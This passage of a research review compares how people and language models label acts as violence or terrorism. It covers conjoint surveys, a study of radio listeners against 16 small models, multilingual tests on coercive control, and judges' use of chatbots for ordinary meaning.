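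*How the Public Defines Terrorism* (Huff and Kertzer, 2018) is the model for this kind of study. The researchers showed 1,400 American adults short summaries of incidents and asked whether each one was terrorism. The tactic, casualties, target, place, perpetrator and motive varied at random. *Public Perceptions of What Qualifies as Terrorism Across Similar Countries* (Skiple, Sohlberg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the design for 6,013 people in Norway, Sweden and Iceland, using a template that allows up to 7,200 different incidents. In one, a Christian organisation bombs a Norwegian military facility and kills one person, with no clear motive.

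Nobody could ask about all 7,200, and nobody needs to. Because the computer fills each slot separately, the bombings in the sample have on average the same mix of victims, targets and motives as the protests. If people call the bombings terrorism more often, the tactic must be the reason. Researchers call the difference an average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

AMCE(bombing) = share of bombings called terrorism − share of protests called terrorism

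Among Icelanders this was 42 percentage points, but the number depends on the baseline. Icelanders were less likely than Norwegians or Swedes to call a protest terrorism, so the effect of a bomb looks larger in Iceland even if people in all three countries react to bombs similarly. Skiple and colleagues therefore also compared the simple share of incidents with each feature that people called terrorism.

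Huff and Kertzer (2017) found that tactics affected Americans' judgments of what counts as terrorism more than deaths did. People were more likely to call a bombing with no casualties terrorism than a shooting that killed two people. They were most likely to apply the label to attacks meant to change policy or overthrow the government, and least likely to apply it to attacks over personal disputes. Whether the target was civilian or military made little difference, although legal definitions rely heavily on that distinction.

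Huff and Kertzer then used their results to predict how Americans would label an incident with the general characteristics of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. If the description gives no clear motive, the predicted chance that someone calls it terrorism is 48 per cent. Adding that the gunman has a history of mental illness lowers this to 35 per cent. If the description instead says that he wanted to change policy, and doesn't mention mental illness, the chance is 66 per cent, or 73 per cent if it also says that he is Muslim. For the attack in San Bernardino, California, their predictions ranged from around 30 per cent to 82 per cent across descriptions that they considered equally plausible.

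These are a model's predictions, not answers to a poll about the two attacks. They should still concern anyone who builds a test set, because respondents label a description of an event, and a majority can call the same event violence under one honest description but not under another.

The weights for "terrorism" probably do not apply to "violence". Bombing an ex-wife's house is as violent as bombing a tax office, but people are less likely to call the first terrorism. A conjoint version of the YouGov survey could still use the same method to study "violence", varying who acts (soldiers, police, a militia, protesters), what they do (shoot, arrest, block a road), whom they do it to and which party holds the presidency. Researchers could then estimate how much of the 55-point gap over the military is due to the actors being soldiers and how much to the president's party.

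People in the three Nordic countries largely agreed on what to call terrorism, whatever their education, gender or politics, although the countries have very different histories of it. A right-wing extremist killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, an Islamist killed five in Sweden in 2017, and Iceland has had no lethal terrorism. In all three, ten deaths instead of none raised the share who said "terrorism" by 19 to 23 points, and a perpetrator with mental health problems lowered it by 22 to 28. Calling the perpetrator a right-wing extremist raised it by 13 to 15 points, but calling him Muslim had no clear effect. In the United States, the Muslim label had the strongest effect of any identity. Skiple and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of effects across the two designs, but the difference in design would not easily explain why different identities mattered.

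### What people say and what they do

In *How Students and the Public Define Terrorism*, Krause, Özturan and Young (2024) spent five years asking students in 31 courses at 12 universities, and members of the public online, to define terrorism. Most defined it as violence meant to spread fear and achieve an objective, often a political one. Almost nobody mentioned religion, though a perpetrator's religion is one of the features that most reliably changes how Americans label an attack.

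One explanation is embarrassment, though the answers were anonymous, which should have reduced it. Another is that people react to a feature because they associate it with something else they care about. Krause and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may call bombings terrorism because they associate bombs with political organisations and guns with ordinary crime, without thinking that terrorism requires a bomb. Religion could similarly serve as a clue to motive. But that can't fully explain its effect, because in the Las Vegas predictions the gunman's religion raised the figure even when the description already included his wish to change policy.

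People may also leave things out of their definitions because they haven't thought about them. One member of the team asks his students to define terrorism in the first week of class, and each time a few write a definition that is far too narrow or too broad, then change it as soon as the class discusses some cases. Courses and video lectures also made people more likely to specify that terrorists are not states and that their victims are civilians, as academics and governments usually do.

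People's stated definitions of violence are a poor guide to what they label as violence. A language model's definition may be no better a guide to its own labels, so researchers need to compare the two before treating the definition as the rule behind the labels.

### When an opponent does it

Who carries out an act can affect how people judge it, even when no one uses force. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter (2023), in *Is terrorism necessarily violent?*, asked Israelis about Palestinian economic sanctions, legal petitions and illegal construction. Many Jewish respondents rated these acts close to violent terrorism and thought security forces would be justified in stopping them. Respondents on the right treated all the Palestinian actions as forms of terrorism, while those on the left ranked them by severity. Calling a nonviolent act terrorism had the most effect on respondents in the political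 centre. Americans who answered similar questions about Iran followed the same pattern but judged less harshly.

Every version of the Israeli study used the same adversary, so we can't tell from it how respondents would have rated a petition from an ally. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter cite earlier experiments in Israel and the United States, by Edwards and Arnon and by Manekin and Mitts, that come closer to testing this. In those experiments, people saw a nonviolent protest as more violent when the protesters belonged to a group with a bad reputation. This is better evidence than the YouGov survey that the label depends on who acts, because the experiments concern the word "violent" and keep the kind of act the same.

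Boches and Cooney (2023), in *What counts as "violence?"*, try to explain why conflict affects what people call violence. Some people stretch the word to cover speech, while others avoid it for clear cases of force, such as smashing property. Boches and Cooney call the amount of disagreement over a word's meaning "semantic divergence", and they trace it to two causes. Violence has become more stigmatised over the past few hundred years, which makes an accusation of violence more damaging. The internet has also helped to create factions whose members are close to one another and distant from everyone else. Each faction then has a reason to apply the word broadly to its opponents and narrowly to itself.

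The YouGov results resemble this pattern. Republicans applied the term more broadly to people who cheer a conservative's death and more narrowly to soldiers under a Republican president, and Democrats did the opposite. But the theory is about how meanings change during a conflict, and a survey taken once cannot show change, since the parties may have disagreed just as much in 1996.

The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed a different account of how such words change. In 2016 he argued that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma, had expanded over several decades, outward to new kinds of case and downward to milder ones, a process he called concept creep. He did not examine "violence", but that concept could expand in the same ways, outward to include online insults and downward to include light shoves.

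Concept creep predicts that people will count more acts as violence over time, perhaps some faster than others. Boches and Cooney's account predicts that they will count more acts by opponents and fewer by their own side. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same questions every few years about acts by both sides. The low Republican figure for the military fits poorly with the idea that the word's meaning only broadens, but it can't refute that idea without an earlier figure for comparison.

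Rudas Neyra (2025), in *On the Attribution of Violence*, thinks the word has kept a core meaning. His evidence is a set of cases without physical force that someone has called violent, such as catcalling, the exploitation of nature and "epistemic violence", an academic term from postcolonial theory. He finds that people who use the word in these cases are claiming that the act is illegitimate in a civil and democratic society, and that it threatens values the society holds sacred, so nobody can treat it as a routine problem.

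This is persuasive as an account of why people want the word. A campaigner who calls catcalling "violence" rather than "rude" is asking for much more than better manners. It is weaker as an account of what the word means, because Rudas Neyra left out every case that involves force. People also call a punch in a pub car park violence, without necessarily thinking that it threatens anything sacred. Perhaps the two features he describes are what remains of the concept for people who take force out of it, while force is still its core for everybody else.

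### One person against another

Most studies of the plain word "violence" concern one person harming another. Rodionova (2025), in *Tower of Babel*, reviews them and finds that four things matter most: what the agent intended, whether the act and the harm were physical, whether the agent had a good reason, and whether the act was morally wrong. People rate an act as more violent when they think the agent meant harm, and less violent when it was a joke. They also rate a blow as less violent when they think a reason made it normal. Athletes in combat sports do not describe their bouts as violence, even though they know they may get hurt. This is evidence against Audi's view that boxing is obviously violent.

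People tend to think of physical acts first when asked about violence. In one study that Rodionova cites, people described situations they considered violence. Between 73 and 76 per cent of the answers from children and adolescents concerned physical violence between people, and 5 to 8 per cent concerned psychological violence. Among adults, the figures were 64 and 18 per cent. *Psychosocial Representations of Gender-Based Violence Among University Students from Northwestern Italy* (Coppola, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from interviews with 40 students. The students considered physical violence the easiest to recognise. They could list many psychological kinds but gave little thought to online violence, even though some had received unwanted explicit images or persistent harassment on social media.

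People may regard online abuse as violence even if they don't mention it unprompted. Rodionova describes another study in which people read about psychological violence and rated it the same whether it happened online or face to face. The examples people give unprompted are a good guide to what they consider typical, but they often leave out cases people would include if asked, just as few people asked to name a fruit say "olive".

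The party differences in the YouGov survey are compatible with Rodionova's finding that ratings of violence vary more with the situation than with the rater. In a 2016 study by Triplett and colleagues, features of the situation accounted for 43 to 45 per cent of the differences in ratings, and characteristics of the rater accounted for only 4 to 9 per cent. In the YouGov survey, party alone was associated with a gap of 55 points on the use of the military. Figures like Triplett's are averages over a whole set of cases, and if the set runs from trivial quarrels to beatings, the differences between cases will be much larger than the differences between people. The effect of party also varied by case in the YouGov survey, and it made no difference to answers about the assault on a politician. Rodionova also restricts her review to violence between individuals, which excludes violence by states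 and crowds, where Democrats and Republicans disagree.

### How serious, and to whom

In several studies, people rated how serious violence is. For *What you say and what I hear* (2021), Sikström, Dahl and colleagues collected 136 written accounts from Americans of an incident in a close relationship, half about physical violence and half about psychological violence. The writers rated how serious their own incidents were from 0 to 10, and 340 other people read some of the accounts and rated them too.

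The victims did not rate the two kinds of violence significantly differently, but the readers did. On average, readers rated physical violence 0.70 points higher than the victims had, and psychological violence 1.03 points lower. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with the victims' for physical violence (0.67) than for psychological violence (0.37). Sikström and colleagues suggest this is because a slap hurts whether or not anyone interprets it, while "you are worthless" hurts only because of what the listener has learned to associate with the words. A reader who doesn't know the couple has to guess those associations.

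The team also swapped the pronouns in the stories, leaving the violence itself unchanged. Readers rated a man's account of physical violence as more serious when they thought it came from a woman. The team estimated that the chance of such a story passing a given threshold of severity rose from 36 to 64 per cent.

Dahl, Ngaosuvan and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children*, repeated the exercise with parents who had seen a current or former partner harm their child. The parents rated the two kinds of violence about equally, at 4.83 for physical and 4.95 for psychological. Swedish laypeople who read the accounts gave 6.44 and 4.86, and social workers gave 6.78 and 5.70. Professional experience did not bring the social workers' ratings closer to the parents', although the researchers had expected it to.

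An act's seriousness doesn't determine whether it is violence. A slow poisoning is much more serious than a slap, but the slap is arguably the clearer case of violence. The people who wrote the accounts had also been asked to describe violence, so the studies don't test which acts people would call violence. They are still useful because anyone who labels written cases is a reader, and in both studies readers rated physical violence as more serious than the people who had suffered or witnessed it did. The results for psychological violence were mixed, since readers rated it as less serious than the victims of partner violence had, while the social workers rated it as more serious than the parents had. A model trained on such labels will learn the readers' view.

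### Definitions and prototypes again

In the conjoint results, each feature made people somewhat more or less likely to say "terrorism", none settled the matter, and a bomb could make up for a lack of deaths. This pattern fits a prototype account, but it does not show that individuals weigh features, because the effects are averages over many people. Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents firmly define terrorism as bombing, and that each of the others gives the same answer to every incident, whatever it contains. The effect of a bomb will then be 40 points, even though nobody is weighing features.

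To tell these apart, researchers need many answers from the same person, to check whether removing one particular feature from an act always changes that person's answer. They cannot check this with group averages, and the YouGov survey is too short, with only six very different acts.

The gap between stated definitions and labels is harder for the classical theory to explain. Its defenders can say that people have definitions they cannot articulate, just as they follow many grammatical rules they cannot state. But the students who revised their definitions after hearing a few cases evidently trusted their judgments about the cases more than their definitions. If the definitions had produced those judgments, the cases should not have surprised them.

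Rodionova ends her review with her own definition, which she offers as a conjecture until someone measures how much each factor matters. She suggests that in everyday thinking, violence is an intentional physical act that aims to cause another person physical harm and does cause it, that is not justified, expected or necessary, and that people regard as reprehensible. This describes the prototype of violence rather well, because each item makes people more inclined to call an act violence, and a beating that meets all of them is a typical case. But the items can't all be necessary conditions, because they would exclude shooting at a neighbour and missing, as well as the psychological violence that adults in her sources mention without prompting.

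A prototype of only physical features would not explain the YouGov results, though. Soldiers using force against civilians should be close to the centre of such a prototype, and praise for a death should be far from it. Evidence suggests that people also consider whether an act was justified. If they are less willing to call an act violence when they think it was justified, Democrats and Republicans could share a concept of violence and still disagree about the soldiers, because they disagree about whether the government was right to send them.

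Researchers could check this by asking respondents whether each act is violence and whether it is justified. If the gap between the parties disappears among people who give the same answer about justification, the parties probably share a moralised concept. If the gap remains, they disagree about what the word means. The first result would need careful interpretation, because a person may decide that an act is violence and only then conclude that it was wrong.

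### Whose usage

For some acts, we can refer to ordinary usage without specifying whose. Ninety-three per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans count assaulting a politician as political violence, so a model that doesn't classifies it differently from most Americans in either party.

Ordinary usage gives no single standard for whether using the military against civilians is violence. Democrats and Republicans are 0.55 apart on that item in total variation distance, so a model cannot be close to both, and an average over the two parties would describe neither. Anyone who scores a model against "ordinary usage" therefore has to specify a population, a date and the exact wording of the question, as in "what Republicans said in April 2026 about 'using the military against civilians'". That standard is narrower than most people hope for from the phrase, and supporters of each answer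 would deny, as Gallie's rival fans do, that the other side's numbers prove anything.

Groups that disagree about cases may still agree about what matters in judging them, as people in the Nordic countries mostly do about terrorism. A model could then match ordinary usage by responding to the same features people do and changing its answer when the facts change. Whether Americans agree that much about "violence" is unknown, because no researcher in these studies randomly varied the features of political acts and asked people whether they would call the acts violence.

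The studies also don't include the insult under the former colleague's photograph. The closest item is praise for a public figure's death. If the answers to that item are any guide, people will want to know who the colleague was before they decide whether to call the insult violence.

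## Comparisons of human and model labels

An Italian radio programme asked its listeners whether it is violence to insult someone in the public comments on a post. About 91 per cent of more than 3,300 listeners said it was. Researchers gave the same sentence to 16 language models, and only eight of them called it violence.

### Twenty-two sentences from a radio show

*On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) reports how radio listeners labelled 22 deliberately provocative sentences, written for them by the host of *Chiacchiericcio*, a programme on Radio Deejay. Some sentences are about protesters who beat a police officer, damage property or block a road. Others are about groping and staring on a bus, insults online and at comedy shows, and speakers who say that a category of people should be "physically eliminated". Listeners had 48 hours to fill in an anonymous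 form that the station shared on Facebook and Instagram. They could answer "violence", "non-violence" or "depend-on" (it depends), and each sentence received at least 3,320 answers.

The team then gave the sentences to 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had to fit on a server with an 8-gigabyte graphics card, so they were small, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They included versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The prompt described each model as a text classification system and instructed it to answer with one of the three labels and no explanation. Two models never returned a valid label, which left 16 models and 352 labels.

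| | Violence | Non-violence | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 72.3% | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Models | 71.9% | 18.8% | 9.4% |

The overall difference between human and model labels is statistically significant (P = 0.0034), mainly because the models answered "non-violence" more often and "it depends" less often. The overall shares for "violence" are almost equal because large differences on individual sentences cancel out. Stellato and colleagues found significant differences on nine of the 22 sentences, after correcting for the number of tests. The table shows the models' percentages as numbers of models, and each cell lists "violence", "non-violence" and "depends" in that order.

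| Sentence | Listeners (%) | Models (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Protesters block a road | 17.3 / 58.7 / 24.0 | 8 / 6 / 2 |
| 7. Someone stares persistently at a stranger on a bus | 45.5 / 17.3 / 37.2 | 3 / 8 / 5 |
| 8. Someone on a bus touches a non-consenting person's buttocks | 98.0 / 1.2 / 0.9 | 14 / 1 / 1 |
| 10. Someone insults a person in private messages | 90.7 / 3.3 / 6.0 | 8 / 7 / 1 |
| 11. Someone insults a person in public comments | 90.8 / 3.2 / 5.9 | 8 / 7 / 1 |
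| 13. A group organises to post insults | 93.6 / 2.4 / 4.2 | 9 / 5 / 2 |
| 14. A group organises to post insults and death threats | 98.8 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 15 / 0 / 1 |
| 16. An audience member insults a comedian | 45.1 / 9.4 / 45.5 | 9 / 6 / 1 |
| 20. A TV host stops a guest from calling for people's elimination | 27.1 / 52.9 / 19.6 | 13 / 2 / 1 |

The models also disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.134. This means that two models picked at random agreed on about 62 per cent of sentences, compared with the roughly 56 per cent expected by chance given how often the models used each label.

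The models' answers varied more than people's on seven of the nine sentences in the table, although the University of Bologna's *How Do Humans and AI Judge Violence?* (2026), a news item about the study, states that people's answers varied more. Two random listeners had an 83 per cent chance of giving the same label to the private insult, compared with 41 per cent for two random models.

Stellato and colleagues also compared how much listeners agreed with each other on each sentence with how much the models did. They measured agreement as the share of each group that chose that group's most common label. The rank correlation between listener and model agreement was 0.694, which they interpret as a sign that people and models converge on the same clear cases. That is plausible for a sentence about a beating, but the correlation does not account for which label each group agreed on. For example,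 13 of the 16 models labelled the sentence about the TV host as violence, but only 27 per cent of listeners did.

### A score that rewards one answer

The study scores each model by how often it matched the listeners' majority label. The scores range from 18.2 to 81.8 per cent and are not reliably related to model size. Two models, a version of Mistral 7B and TranslateGemma 4B, answered "violence" to all 22 sentences and scored 77.3 per cent, so "violence" must have been the majority label for 17 sentences (17/22 = 0.773). Stellato and colleagues don't report this number or the others calculated below from their published figures.

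The best model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched 18 majority labels. It answered "violence" 21 times and "non-violence" once, and its scores on the different groups of sentences imply that the "non-violence" was for the road-blocking protesters. A program that always answered "violence" would have matched 17 labels. Twelve of the 16 models scored lower than that.

Across the models, the correlation between the score and the number of "violence" answers is 0.92. The score mostly reflects how readily a model answers "violence", so it is weak evidence of whether larger models understand the concept better.

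The ranking changes when Cohen's kappa is used. Kappa is 0 for the two models that always gave the same answer and just under 0.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. It is about 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B, although that model matched only 15 majority labels. Gemma answered "violence" only 13 times, so it would have matched fewer labels by chance. With 22 sentences, one different answer could reverse the order of Llama and Gemma, so neither is clearly better.

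One of the majority labels also rests on a narrow margin. For the audience member who insults a comedian, "it depends" beat "violence" by 45.5 to 45.1 per cent, or about 13 people. A switch by fewer than ten listeners would have made "violence" the majority label and given the two constant models a score of 81.8 per cent. Comparing whole label distributions avoids this problem.

### Which sentence divides people and models most

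By total variation distance, the models differed most from the listeners on the sentence about the TV host, at ½ × (0.54 + 0.40 + 0.13), or about 0.54. The distance was about 0.41 for both the private and the public insult, and 0.39 for the insult to the comedian. On that last sentence, the models and the listeners gave fairly similar shares of "violence", but many listeners said "it depends" and only one model did.

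The paper gives the opposite order, with the online insults first. It measures the size of each difference with Cramér's V, which is 0.152 for the private insult and 0.084 for the TV host. For two groups, the formulas are:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / N)

O is the number of times a group gave a label, E is the number expected if both groups had the same distribution, and N is the total number of answers. The researchers estimate the shared distribution by pooling both groups' answers. With 16 models and about 3,330 listeners, almost all the pooled answers come from listeners.

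Only about 3.5 per cent of the pooled answers to the private insult were "non-violence", so E for the models is 0.56, but seven models gave that answer. Because E is so small, this cell contributes (7 − 0.56)² / 0.56, or about 74, of a total χ² of about 77. For the TV host, E for "violence" answers from the models is 4.4, and 13 models gave that answer. This gap is larger than the one for the insult, but it adds only about 17 to χ² because E is larger. V therefore gives extra weight to answers that are rare among listeners. With as many models as listeners and the same percentages, V would have been 0.54 for the TV host and 0.48 for the private insult.

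The same imbalance affects the significance tests. On the sentence about insults and death threats, 15 models answered "violence" and one answered "it depends". That single answer was enough to produce a significant difference, because the expected count for "it depends" was about 0.08. Statisticians usually advise against a chi-square test when expected counts fall below about five.

Small samples also affect total variation distance. Sixteen answers drawn at random from the listeners' own answers would differ from them by about 0.13 on average for the TV host and 0.07 for the private insult. The actual distances are far larger, so the differences are probably real. The order of the distances is less certain, because the gap between 0.54 and 0.41 equals about two models' answers.

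It is also unclear what population the 16 models represent. Five belong to the Gemma family and four to Qwen, and the share of models that answered "violence" depends on which models the team could run. Each model labelled each sentence only once, so this share doesn't show how often any one model would choose that label if asked many times.

### Do the models have a physical concept of violence?

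Stellato and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on a prototype of violence centred on physical force or direct bodily harm, while the listeners extend the concept to serious psychological and reputational harm. The responses to the online insults support this, as do the responses to two sentences about a group that organises to post abuse. The two sentences are identical except that one adds death threats. This addition raises the number of models answering "violence" from nine to 15 but barely changes the listeners' answers.

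The other two sentences that stand out do not fit so well with the idea that the models require physical force. Protesters who block a road need not use force against anyone, yet eight models called this violence, compared with 17 per cent of listeners. The TV host only interrupts a guest, who never gets to speak. If the models required physical force, they should have been less willing than people to call either case violence.

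Six of the 16 models labeled at least 20 sentences "violence", so their answers are weak evidence about any particular case. Their scores on each group of sentences and how often they used each label are enough to work out almost all of their individual answers. Subtracting these answers leaves those of the other ten models, which used the other labels more often.

| Sentence | Listeners answering "violence" | Ten remaining models answering "violence" |
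|---|---|---|
| Staring on a bus | 45.5% | 0 |
| Groping on a bus | 98.0% | 8 |
| Private insult | 90.7% | 2 |
| Public insult | 90.8% | 2 |
| Organised insults | 93.6% | 3 |
| Organised insults and death threats | 98.8% | 9 |
| Insult to a comedian | 45.1% | 3 |
| Blocking a road | 17.3% | 3 |
| Interrupted TV guest | 27.1% | 7 or 8 |

This makes the physical prototype more plausible. Only two of the ten models labeled the public insult violence, and none labeled the staring violence, although nearly half the listeners did. Blocking a road is no longer much of a counterexample. Three models labeled it "violence", five "non-violence" and two "it depends", which is fairly close to how the listeners split. Most of the models that labeled it violence also gave that label to almost everything else.

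The TV host remains a counterexample. Stellato and colleagues think the models give more weight to violent intent and content than to the fact that the host prevented the speech. The prompt may also matter, because it asked the models to classify a sentence, not to judge whether the act in it was violent. A model could have labelled what the sentence mentions, as a content filter does. The sentences about the TV host and death threats both mention killing, while the others about insults don't.

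Two other sentences could help to test this explanation. In both, protesters whistle and shout to stop a speaker at a conference. In the first, the speaker wants to say that a category of people deserves better protection of their rights, and in the second, that they should be physically eliminated. The protesters do the same thing in both, so a model that labels the second as more violent is probably reacting to the violent language rather than to their conduct. Stellato and colleagues do not compare the two sentences.

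The listeners' concept differs from the models' in more than breadth. Listeners were half as likely to call an insult violence when it targeted a comedian on stage as when it targeted someone on social media, while the ten models hardly distinguished between the two settings. Listeners may have thought that comedians expect heckling, which would fit Rodionova's finding that people rate expected harm as less violent.

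These results call for caution because the six models were separated out after their answers were known, and ten models is a very small sample. One of the ten, Llama 3.2 1B, also gave almost constant answers, with "it depends" for 17 sentences.

### The listeners, the labels and the language

The listeners are a weak standard for ordinary usage. They follow one radio programme and chose to take part, and the form didn't record their age, sex, education or politics. Stellato and colleagues acknowledge that the answers probably reflect this group more than the general population.

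The listeners applied the word "violence" widely. Judging by the models' scores, it was their most common answer even for two consenting people who engage in obscene acts on a bus in front of other passengers. Some listeners may have been thinking of the unwilling passengers. Others may have used "violence" for anything they found unacceptable, since the form gave them no other way to condemn it.

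The researchers had only the percentages for each sentence, not each person's answers. Like the averages in the conjoint experiments, these percentages cannot show whether listeners followed a definition or weighed several features.

The models rarely answered "it depends", partly because of the study's design. Ten of the 16 never used the label, "Depend-on", and Llama 3.2 1B alone accounted for 17 of its 33 uses. Without that model, the label's share of answers falls from 9.4 to 4.8 per cent, which seems to strengthen the team's conclusion that models reduce ambiguity to definite answers. But the prompt told the models to act as a classifier and not to explain. In ordinary conversation, the same models might have listed the considerations on both sides, and the researchers note that models tend to justify their answers unless a prompt prevents it. Some models may also have avoided "Depend-on"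 because it is odd English for a label.

The listeners were an Italian audience, but the paper prints the sentences and the prompt in English and doesn't state whether the models were given the sentences in Italian. If they were given English, some of the difference between human and model labels could come from translation or from differences between *violenza* and "violence".

The results for groups of sentences are harder to trust than those for single sentences, because the group sizes are inconsistent. In the text, Stellato and colleagues describe six verbal items, five symbolic acts, seven items about relations between people, and four about omission, exclusion or indifference, but their list of sentences has 12, one, eight and one, respectively. The significant difference on "omission, exclusion and indifference" therefore comes from one sentence, about the roadblock, in which the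 protesters do something rather than fail to do it. The finding that people and models agree on symbolic acts also rests on one sentence, about the couple on the bus. Stellato and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the discussion that models and people diverge where violence is symbolic.

### How models respond to conflict

Other research examines how a model would respond to a conflict. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (Myers and Gao, 2025) uses ten short scenarios from a questionnaire that psychologists developed by interviewing offenders and other people in Canada. In one, a man with a full shopping cart cuts in front of you in a slow line. The possible responses range from ignoring him to hitting, kicking or tackling him.

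Myers and Gao told the models to answer as people of different races and ages from different places in the United States, which produced 1,080 prompts for each model. The models always picked the most passive response when they had to choose from the list, but mostly described polite ways of dealing with the conflict when they could write freely.

The researchers then measured the probability that five models assigned to prewritten passive, non-violent and violent responses. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ranked the violent response highest 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Myers and Gao conclude that polite answers can hide violent tendencies.

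A model can assign a sentence a high probability because it is short or uses common words, so a high probability is not enough to show that the model is likely to produce the sentence or recommend what it describes. When Myers and Gao excluded GPT-4o's paraphrases and used only the human-written responses, some of the differences between personas changed substantially, which suggests that wording affected the measurements.

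Neither measure shows which acts a model would call violent, because Myers and Gao had already decided that hitting the man was violent and talking to him was not. A model that always punches the man and a model that always lets him keep his place might both call an angry remark violence.

### Studies of models from 2026

Several studies of violence have tested newer models, but none compares how models and ordinary people use the word "violence". *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed with using violence to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The four versions of the question varied the victim's gender and the type of violence. On a scale from 1 to 7, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time.

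Some larger models also repeat the same answer regardless of the details. But the question already calls the act violence, so two models could give opposite ratings even if they apply the word to exactly the same cases.

*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) compares systems that review clips from films, web videos and news. It takes the violence labels in an existing dataset as correct, so it measures whether a system reproduces those labels, not whether most people would agree with them. It also gives a small example of how much a definition matters. When the definition of a threat included giving orders, a model marked 715 lines of speech as threats, and many of these were ordinary commands in films. When the definition was limited to threats of violence, the model marked 129.

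*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) is the closest study to a test of non-physical violence. It examines coercive control, a pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that one partner uses to restrict the other's freedom. In its scenario, a woman's boyfriend wants to track her phone and gets upset when she refuses. She asks a model to help her write a letter in which she apologises, takes all the blame and promises to do what he says. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages and scored 3,528 replies on whether the model wrote the letter and whether it described the situation as control or coercion.

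In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter. Claude also named the control in every language, and GPT-5.5 nearly always took the protective steps the researchers were looking for. Both models recognised a harmful pattern without any physical force or threat of it. But the researchers scored whether a model named the control, not whether it used the word "violence", so a model could score well and still reserve that word for physical force. They also took their standard for a good reply from advocates for victims, not from a survey of how most people would describe the situation.

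The other five models' answers depended heavily on the language. When affection was the boyfriend's only stated motive, they identified his behaviour as controlling in 64 per cent of English replies, 86 per cent of Russian ones and 53 per cent of Hindi ones. The Hindi figure rose to 83 per cent when the woman said he wanted to look after her, and fell to 40 per cent when she said an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him. A researcher who compares Italian listeners with models that read English may therefore get different results from one who uses Italian for both.

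Models that named the control did not always act on it. The five models named it about as often in Chinese as in English, but wrote the letter much more often in Chinese. DeepSeek's model declined outright in 2 per cent of Chinese replies, compared with 84 per cent of English ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that developers outside the English-speaking world may do less safety training in their own languages, although their data cannot establish the cause. Researchers therefore need to study both a model's labels and its behaviour.

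### Models as guides to ordinary meaning in law

Whether a model uses words as people do also matters to lawyers, because American judges often interpret a statute or contract by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, has asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". He argued that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from so much text, from novels to comment threads.

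In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes from another team's survey of more than 1,300 Americans. Each dispute depends on the meaning of a term in the policy, such as whether a car's satellite navigation system is an "accessory". The survey collected about 30 answers per dispute, so the researchers could compare the models with the split among respondents as well as with the majority.

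Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models. Three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, and six gave the same answer to at least 127. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks, and the comparison also fits the two models that called all of Stellato's sentences violence. In Purushothama and colleagues' tests, small changes in the question, such as reversing the order of "yes" and "no", also changed many answers.

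GPT-4 did best, with probabilities that explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered the loss. With a threshold chosen using the human answers, those probabilities predicted the majority answer in 83 per cent of disputes. GPT-4 improved on its baseline by more than Llama 3.2 3B did on the radio sentences, although Llama's accuracy was similar, at 81.8 per cent. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent of disputes. GPT-4 closed more than half of the gap between that score and a perfect one, while Llama 3.2 3B closed a fifth of the gap from its own baseline.

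Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one dispute, an artist fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the walls below. Her insurance covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the loss, but only 17 per cent of people did.

Martínez (2025) is more optimistic in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. He found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of disputes drawn from real American cases, and on 83 per cent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. He concluded that models can track popular consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, who describe these results, think judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time. The two conclusions are compatible because Martínez compares models with judges, who also misjudge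 ordinary usage, while his critics ask whether models are good enough to rely on.

More recent models are more consistent, but this has not fully solved the problem. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which GPT-5's answers were fairly stable across phrasings when it reasoned first, but still didn't correlate well with people's judgments. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that leading models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed, but still sometimes give implausible answers.

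*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models aren't yet ready for use in judges' chambers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the paper distinguishes reliability, or whether a model answers consistently, from whether its answers measure how people understand a term. GPT-5's results illustrate the distinction, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

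Judge Newsom's argument has a further weakness. Purushothama and colleagues explain that a model asked about a word's meaning may draw on what people write about the word, such as dictionary entries and forum debates, rather than on how they use it. For "violence" the two could differ considerably, because people write at length about whether speech can be violence but rarely explain that a punch is violence. A model trained on such writing could reproduce the gap between people's stated definitions and their labels.

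None of the insurance disputes is about the meaning of "violence", and results for "accessory" may not apply to it. People have little reason to care whether a navigation system counts as an accessory unless they are making a claim, and calling something an accessory doesn't condemn it. The term closest to "violence" in this legal debate is "physically restrained". In *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether that term applies when someone holds a person at gunpoint without touching them.

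## Experiments in which models state and repair definitions

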